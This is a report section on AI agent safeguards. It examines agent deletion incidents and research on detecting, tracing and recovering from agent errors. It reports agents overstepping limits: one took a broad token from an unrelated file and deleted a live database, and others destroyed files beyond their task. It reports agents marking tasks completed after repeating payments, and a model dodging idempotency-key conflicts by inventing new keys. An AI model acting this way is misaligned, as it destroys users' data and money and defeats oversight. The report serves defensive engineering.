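Staging can delay an outside effect but can't make it reversible. Once Cordon has sent a message, it can only record what it sent and leave any compensation to a later step. Some effects also can't wait until the end of the task. An agent that needs information from a colleague has to send its question and read the answer before it can continue, so the message must leave the outbox before the agent has done most of the work that a final check would examine.

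## What do real incidents show about missing or late checks?

The best-known accidents with agents are deletions. In each one described here, a single tool call destroyed the data with no separate commit step, so any later check could only discover the loss. Most of the accounts come from the person who lost the data. The exception is PocketOS, whose hosting company also published its version.

### PocketOS: a live database deleted from a test environment

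In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, had the agent working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent ran in the code editor Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6. Crane described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, an employee of the hosting company Railway, wrote its response, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

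| Time | Event | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Crane creates an access token for managing web domains, which can also delete data | Crane; Railway confirms the token's broad access |
| Friday 24 April, afternoon | The agent meets a credential mismatch in staging and decides to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage | Crane; Railway confirms that nobody asked for a deletion |
| Same afternoon | The agent finds the token in a file unrelated to its task | Crane; Railway confirms that the token was on the user's machine |
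| Same afternoon | One request deletes the live volume, in nine seconds | Both; the nine seconds come from Crane |
| Within ten minutes | Crane alerts Railway | Crane |
| Over 30 hours later | PocketOS is running on a three-month-old backup, and Railway can't say whether it can recover the rest | Crane |
| Later | Railway recovers the database | Railway |

The agent's first wrong assumption was apparently that the deletion would affect only staging. Its own explanation, given when Crane questioned it afterwards, is weak evidence for this. The volume's name also supports it, since it was the same in staging and in the live system, according to Crane's interview with Aquino (2026) in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*.

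The last chance to prevent the deletion came just before the request, when a checker could have looked up which environment was using the volume. Crane suggests making someone type the volume's name before a deletion. That probably would not have helped here, since a person who expected to delete the staging volume would have typed the same name. The confirmation would also have had to show the environment.

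Two safeguards were in place. Railway's server checked the token, which was valid. The agent also had written rules, including one against destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. But the agent deleted the volume with a web request, which isn't a git command, and no program enforced the rule anyway. The agent applied the rule to the deletion only when Crane asked for an explanation.

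Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives complete control. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, but conceded that the broad one was the easiest to create. Crane believed that the deletion had destroyed the recent backups, and Railway's documentation seemed to confirm this. Abdelwahab said that the deletion had only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site. The evidence that PocketOS got all its data back is Railway's own statement.

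The agent also happened to send its deletion request straight to the server, the one route that offered no way to undo it. The request took effect at once, whereas a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse it. Railway has since added the same delay to direct requests. Crane was watching the screen during the deletion and soon received texts that systems were down. With a 48-hour delay, those texts would have come in time to save the data, without anyone having to foresee the agent's mistake.

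### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer lost a smaller live database behind a personal website that compares software tools. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. These facts rest on the developer's own account, a Reddit post retold in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026).

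The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command in the database tool Prisma that compares two versions of a database's structure. One setting takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's saved list of changes. The agent entered the live database's address, so Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about tools. The saved list was also out of date, so the tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely.

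A reviewer could easily have approved this command, because its name suggests a harmless comparison. The general checks on tool calls described earlier would also have passed it, because the address was real, correctly formatted, and one the agent was allowed to use. A simple program could have stopped it by refusing any command whose shadow address matches the live one, but someone would have had to know about this danger in advance to write it.

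A few minutes after the command, the agent noticed the problem itself. It interrupted its routine updates, wrote that it had to stop and assess possible damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Agents often notice a mistake one step later, which is soon enough to correct a wrong click but was too late to prevent this loss. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild part of the site.

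### Ten successful tasks and 48,218 deleted files

In September 2026 a developer had Claude Code repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). The last task was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy on which the agent tested its repairs.

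Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, gives the fullest account of what followed. The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The agent's script followed them into the developer's live project. In 103 seconds it deleted 55,550 files, 7,332 from the old mirror and 48,218 from the live project.

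The mistake was assuming that everything that appeared to be inside the mirror was really there, so a check needed to test that assumption. A preview of the deletion might not have exposed the mistake, because Windows lists a file reached through a junction under the junction's own path. A checker who only confirmed that every path began with the mirror's folder would have approved all 55,550 deletions. The script needed to find each folder's true location or skip junctions. A trial on a small folder containing one junction would also have revealed the fault.

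Checks at regular intervals would have prevented little of the damage. A checker would have found good work after each of the first ten tasks, and all the damage happened in under two minutes during the eleventh. More than 500 files were lost each second, so if a person had needed ten seconds to read a warning and stop the script, over 5,000 files would have been lost in that time.

After the script finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. The developer had no current copy on another computer, and the script had also damaged the project's Git history, which was stored in the same folder. Git could still list thousands of file names, but the data needed to restore the files was gone.

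In Saw_Moe's forum post *Claude deleted my one week work!*, the agent admitted to deleting the whole application directory instead of the one conflicting folder it had meant to remove. Its delete command had already been running for more than 16 minutes. A time limit might have saved some files, unless the command had deleted everything in the first few seconds and then hung.

### A safety test on real files

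In August 2026, an agent deleted a developer's files while testing a safeguard. According to the developer's post, preserved by Campbell (2026), Claude was building a sandbox and tested it by running a delete command on the developer's home directory. "The sandbox didn't work," the developer wrote. The loss was 700 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

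The two accounts suggest different mistakes. The developer says the agent chose to point the test at the real directory. Tom's Hardware blames a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different values. If that is right, the agent may have planned a harmless test that ended up pointing at the wrong folder, and a checker would have needed the variable's value as well as the command's text to catch the mistake. The developer also blamed the model Fable, while Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's software had automatically switched to Opus 4.8 before the deletion.

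Under either explanation, the test was safe only if the sandbox being tested already worked. The agent could have considered what would happen if the sandbox failed, and then run the test in a disposable folder on a machine that held nothing else of value.

Tom's Hardware reported a related accident that month in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. While trying to undo an error, the agent mistook the real home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. A repair can therefore need the same checks as the original work.

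An older case needed much less investigation. In December 2025, Claude Code was supposed to delete some project folders on a user's Mac and ran this command, which Willison (2025) quotes:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The last item, `~/`, stands for the user's entire home directory. The user lost documents, family photos and years of project files, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. The deletion also removed the saved passwords, so Claude Code could no longer connect to its own service. Claude later found the stray path by reading the user's log, but a program could have found it before the command ran. A rule against deleting a home directory would have been enough, and unlike a block on every `rm -rf`, it would have allowed the legitimate part of the job.

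### Which moment could have stopped each deletion?

| Case | At an earlier tool call | At the deletion itself, which was also the commit | At synthesis, presentation or challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, when the agent took a token from an unrelated file | Yes, by looking up which environment used the volume | No |
| Website database, July 2026 | Not clear from the account | Yes, by comparing the shadow and live addresses | No |
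| Sandbox test, August 2026 | Yes, when the agent designed the test | Yes, by establishing which folder the command would delete | No |
| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Yes, when the agent wrote the script | Yes, by finding each folder's true location | No |
| Stray path, December 2025 | Not clear from the account | Yes, by reading the command | No |

The last column is the same in every row because these cases became known through headlines about agents doing something drastic in the middle of a run. A wrong figure that a reviewer could have caught when the work was presented doesn't make that kind of headline, so the table isn't evidence against checking finished work.

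"Yes" also means only that the necessary evidence was available. Asking the user to approve the command might not have stopped any of these deletions. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment let even a clearly dangerous command through, and several of the commands here looked much less dangerous.

Missing checks were only part of the problem, since most of the agents also had more access than their task required and some of the developers had no usable recent backup.

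| Case | Missing check | Excessive permission | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Which environment the volume belonged to | Domain token that could delete data across the account | Recent copies seemed lost, but Railway reports a full recovery |
| Website database | Whether the shadow database was the live one | Direct write access to the live database | Partial |
| Sandbox test | What would happen if the sandbox failed | Ability to delete the real home directory | No recovery reported |
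| 48,218 files | Where the folder links led | Ability to delete originals it only had to copy | No current copy elsewhere; local history damaged |
| Stray path | Whether a target was the home directory | Ability to delete the whole home directory | No recovery reported |

In the PocketOS incident, a token limited to domains would have made the server refuse the request, looking up the environment would have exposed the mistake, and a 48-hour delay would have left time to reverse it. Any one of these changes would have been enough, so counting the case only as a failure of checking would be misleading.

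Narrower permissions can prevent mistakes that nobody predicted. In the September case, a ban on writing to the live project would have stopped the script even if nobody had thought about junctions. But an agent needs some permissions to do its job. If it may delete a mirror that holds the only copy of yesterday's repairs, a permission check will let it delete the repairs too.

### The television season that an agent probably didn't delete

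In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had let an agent into its server, where it deleted the edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The agent apparently had nothing to do with the accident. The broadcaster TV4 confirmed only a "technical breakdown" that day and had no knowledge of an agent's involvement, according to Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026). The story reached the American press by the next day (Gil, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, 2026).

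*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported on 19 October that TV4 had since investigated and found that human error caused the deletion, a backup failed, and no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to re-edit the season, which pushed the premiere from 22 November into 2027. TV4's explanation also comes from one interested party, but a named executive and an investigation are more credible than anonymous sources, so the case doesn't belong in a table of agent failures.

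### How far incident reports can be trusted

Several articles about the same incident often rely on one witness. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both rely on TechRadar, which relied on the developer's Reddit post. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post is no longer online, and Antipov found no independent confirmation of how many files were lost. Four articles in three languages therefore add little evidence beyond one deleted post.

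Details also change in retelling. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the PocketOS agent found a key for Amazon's cloud service, but Crane and Railway agree that it was a Railway token. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, describes Cursor as operated by Anthropic, which only supplied the model. Smith's mistake matters more for checkpoint placement because it directs attention to the wrong company's permissions. Incident databases have the same weaknesses because they rely on such reports. The entry on PocketOS in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing draws on three reports and says that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data.

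Even accurate incident reports can't provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar actions went well. Five disastrous deletions would mean one failure in 2,000 if agents had made 10,000 comparable deletions, but one in two million if they had made ten million. Similarly, the number of reports could rise because agents are making mistakes more often, more people are using them, or journalists have become more interested.

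Incident reports also leave out the harm that checks prevented. If Railway's server had refused the token, Crane would have had little to write about. A collection of accidents includes each safeguard's failures but almost none of its successes, so it can't show which safeguard works best. It also omits the problems caused by checks that blocked harmless work.

The largest gap in these incidents is probably quiet errors. People noticed these deletions within minutes because their systems stopped working or the agent told them. If an agent copies the wrong column into a fuel report, everything keeps running, and the company may base next year's budget on the figure without ever learning it was wrong. The failed coding runs and factory models described earlier give a better idea of such errors, because researchers compared every result with what it should have been.

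## What has to happen after a check finds an error?

After a check finds an error, the agent or the harness still has to trace it to its source and choose a response. Agents often make mistakes at this stage, even when the check was right.

### Detected errors that stay unrepaired

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured detection and repair separately for ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Language models marked the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the run up to that point and ran the benchmark's tests to determine whether the solution was correct before the agent checked it.

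The agents checked 99.53 per cent of their solutions. They detected 61.43 per cent of the wrong ones and repaired 49.36 per cent of those they detected. Multiplying the last two figures suggests that they repaired roughly 30 per cent of all wrong solutions. This is approximate because each figure is an average over ten agents. If the agents that detect more errors also repair more of them, the true share is higher. Repair rates varied much more between agents (24 to 76 per cent) than detection rates (49 to 72 per cent).

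The solution was wrong in 92.65 per cent of cases where a check reported an error, but right in only 51.52 per cent of cases where it found none. The second figure is low partly because a clean result is weaker evidence when most solutions are wrong, and the published rates imply that only about a third of first solutions were right.

Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller models to check and repair better. Each small model first produces a solution, then a stronger model takes over to check it and repair any faults. The small model learns only from the stronger model's part of successful runs, so it sees how to handle its own kinds of mistakes. Success on Terminal-Bench rose by 9.7 to 16.9 percentage points, 4.5 to 8.6 points more than when the small models learned from the stronger model's complete runs. On average, first solutions improved by 5.5 points and the improvement between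 first and final solution grew by 7.2 points, so better repair explains only part of the increase.

### Finding where the error began

An agent that repairs only the visible fault can leave its cause in place. For example, rewriting a rejected command does little good if the agent is wrong about which program is installed. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs on software, command-line and biology tasks. The agent failed to solve the task in 69.5 per cent of the runs with a marked mistake. Faulty actions, such as rejected commands, were the most common kind of mistake, but about two thirds of them resulted from an earlier mistake.

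As in the coding runs described earlier, the cause can lie well before the failure. In 78 failed banking runs from *AgentTether* (2026), the first required step that the agent missed or violated came a median of four required steps before the end.

General models seldom find the exact first mistake in a long run, but they often come close. On the software tasks, GPT-5.5 identified the right step in 22 per cent of failed runs and came within three steps in 49 per cent. That may be accurate enough for choosing which saved state to restore, provided any miss is on the early side, because going back three steps too far only means redoing a little work, while stopping three steps short leaves the mistake in place.

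Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, that locates first mistakes better than the general models. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, the success rate rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent. But this gain came from picking a good attempt, so it doesn't show that locating a mistake helps an agent repair it.

The first mistake may also not be the right thing for a harness to locate. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted an agent many times from different points in 47 failed coding runs and measured how often it succeeded. Four language models had marked the first mistake in the same runs. At 66 per cent of the marked steps, the agent's chance of success didn't drop. Those steps may still have been mistakes, but ones the agent usually recovers from, or makes so reliably that its chance of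 success was already low.

The labels didn't help with deciding when to give up on a run, though. Restarting the task once the measurements showed better odds for a new attempt raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting it at a model's label lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08. The measurements took an average of 331 continuations per run, too many for a harness to run during ordinary work.

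### Six ways to respond

| Response | When it works | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | The fault was temporary, such as an overloaded server | Any wrong assumption behind the step, and any effect of the first attempt |
| Replan | The approach was wrong but the work so far is usable | Changes made under the old plan |
| Correct the stored belief | The agent's notes are wrong and the right value is available | Everything already built on the wrong value |
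| Restore a saved state | A copy from before the error exists | Effects outside the saved files and conversation |
| Compensate for an outside effect | The service offers an opposite action, such as a cancellation | Fees, and whatever people saw or did in the meantime |
| Stop and ask | The harness can't tell what happened, or another attempt could do harm | The error, until someone deals with it |

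One error can require several of these. For example, once the wrong fuel report is public, fixing it takes both a corrected note and a published correction.

An agent that replans after a correction may not keep to the new plan. The agents in *AgentTether* followed a correct diagnosis at first, then drifted back to their old behaviour or kept making changes after the fix was in place. The financial agents described earlier also kept numbers that a check had marked as wrong. A harness should therefore check again after the next few steps.

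Correcting an agent's belief helps only if the new belief is true. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this by pausing agents just after they had changed a database, then independently varying whether the record reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change. Two models then continued the work. When the change was missing, task completion was 28 per cent after a false report of success and 45 per cent after a true report of failure. When the change was present, completion was 49 per cent after a true report of success and 38 per cent after a false report of failure. A harness should therefore check the database before it edits the agent's notes.

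### Restoring a saved state

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's conversation and working files each time the model makes a decision. A stuck agent can choose an earlier point, and the system restores both and adds a note about what went wrong. In tests on 50 runs in which the agent had repeatedly failed the same requirement, agents starting from identical copies of those runs completed 30 per cent of the tasks with the system and 8 per cent without it.

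On the study's full set of 82 engineering tasks, the researchers also removed one part of the system at a time:

| What the system restored | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Files and conversation, with a note about the failed attempt | 87.8% |
| Files only, with the note | 65.9% |
| Nothing, so the agent carried on from where it was | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, without a note | 51.2% |
| Conversation only, with the note | 43.9% |

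Restoring the conversation but not the files was much worse than restoring nothing. The agent then has a conversation from before the mistake and files from after it, the same kind of mismatch that caused harm in the database experiment. Without a note, nothing stops the agent from trying the same thing again.

These results come from a setting where detection was easy, because the benchmark described the first failed requirement each time an agent submitted its work. An agent with a silent error gets no such message, so it has no reason to go back.

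Restoring a saved state also fails if that state already contains the cause of the error. Suppose the fuel-cost agent writes a plan at step 12 to take the third-quarter figure from the budget column. The harness saves its state after steps 10, 20 and 30, and a reviewer rejects the report at step 35. If the harness restores the state from step 20 or step 30, it restores the plan too, and the agent reads the wrong column again. Only the state from step 10 predates the plan, and the agent still needs a note about the budget column so that it doesn't write the same plan again.

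*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The harness restores the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. The system keeps lessons from the abandoned attempt, but the agent has to recheck any observation that depended on an action the restore has undone. For example, a note that the draft report is finished is no longer true once the agent is back at step 10.

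A check may already have rejected the newest saved state. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental edit that fails a check. A harness that always restores the latest copy brings back the failed edit. The agent might still repair it and deliver a good document, in which case a test of the final result wouldn't reveal that the harness had restored the wrong version. Even the approved version needs another check before reuse, because its approval may have expired.

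Developers should also find out what their framework saves. According to Microsoft, a saved state in its Agent Framework includes shared data and pending messages, but includes a component's own data only if the developer has written code to save it.

### Operations that are safe to repeat

After a restore, an agent often repeats steps it has already carried out. This is harmless if the steps are idempotent, meaning doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" is idempotent, but sending 40,000 euros to a supplier isn't. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery*, tells developers to make every step idempotent before relying on saved states.

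Payment services usually prevent duplicate payments with an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service stores the label and the result. If another request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result instead of paying again.

An agent can accidentally defeat this safeguard. Suppose the harness saves the agent's state at step 40, and at step 42 the agent pays a supplier using a key it generated. A later check fails, and the harness restores step 40. The agent's record no longer includes the payment, so it writes the request again with a new key, and the service treats it as a different payment and sends the money twice. To prevent this, the harness can assign one key to each intended payment and store it where a restore can't erase it. Security researchers also study how attackers could exploit requests that agents regenerate after a restore.

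Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often nine models repeated actions in 25,930 simulated runs. When a request took effect but the service's reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5 per cent of cases, because they first looked up whether it had happened. When the request was still on its way during the lookup, they found nothing and repeated the action 56 per cent of the time.

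However carefully an agent checks, it can't tell a lost request from a slow one, because in both cases it sees a timeout and then no result. If it waits ten minutes and retries, but the original request takes eleven minutes, both will take effect. Waiting before a retry is safe only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

Keys work much better. When every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key, the share of runs with a repeated action fell from 28 to 4 per cent. The remaining repeats came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second, for example by adding `-retry1`. Agents rarely noticed that they had repeated an action. In 90 per cent of the main experiment's runs with a repeated action, the agent reported the task as completed.

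Li introduced those faults on purpose. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied failures that arose naturally when an agent's code crashed after some of its actions had taken effect. They estimate that about one in four of the agents' attempts to continue did harm (95 per cent interval, 16 to 34 per cent). Most of the runs came from older or small models. Two thirds of the harmful attempts repeated an action. The rest took a new, wrong action, such as emptying a user's shopping cart or ordering the wrong product, and a key can't prevent those.

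In a small pilot, the researchers gave the original actions fixed keys. The harness reported three conflicts when the model tried to repeat finished work, and each time the model got around the conflict by choosing a new key. Calculating the key from the content of the request would prevent this, but it can also block legitimate repeats. If an agent adds a product to a cart, empties the cart, and then needs the product again, the second request to add it would have the same key as the first.

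### Undoing an effect outside the workspace

Restoring files doesn't undo actions with outside effects, such as booking a flight. To undo those, the harness needs a compensating action, which is a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. Their system first retries the car booking if the fault looks temporary, then looks for an alternative. If both fail, it cancels the earlier bookings in an order that respects their dependencies, using a log of what the agent did and a list that pairs each action with its compensating action.

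If the system can't find a way to undo an action, it treats the action as having had no effects. This is reasonable for a search but wrong for an email, which has effects that can't be undone. A safer default would be to report such actions to a person. A compensating action also needs its own check, because an agent that is wrong about what it booked may cancel a reservation the customer had made earlier.

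### Stopping to ask

An agent that doesn't know whether its payment went through can ask someone with access to the account. In Li's experiment, one service offered no way to look up past actions. After a fault there, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87 per cent of cases and repeated the action in 13 per cent. When they could look up past actions, they mostly did so, and repeated the action in 28 to 31 per cent of cases. The simulated operator always knew what had happened and replied within 15 minutes, which most companies can't promise.

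A safeguard can also discourage an agent from asking the operator for help. Li added one that told the agent it would verify an action before allowing a repeat. When requests were still in transit, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3 per cent of cases, down from 12, and its rate of repeated actions rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Asking would have helped, but the safeguard's lookup couldn't detect those requests either.
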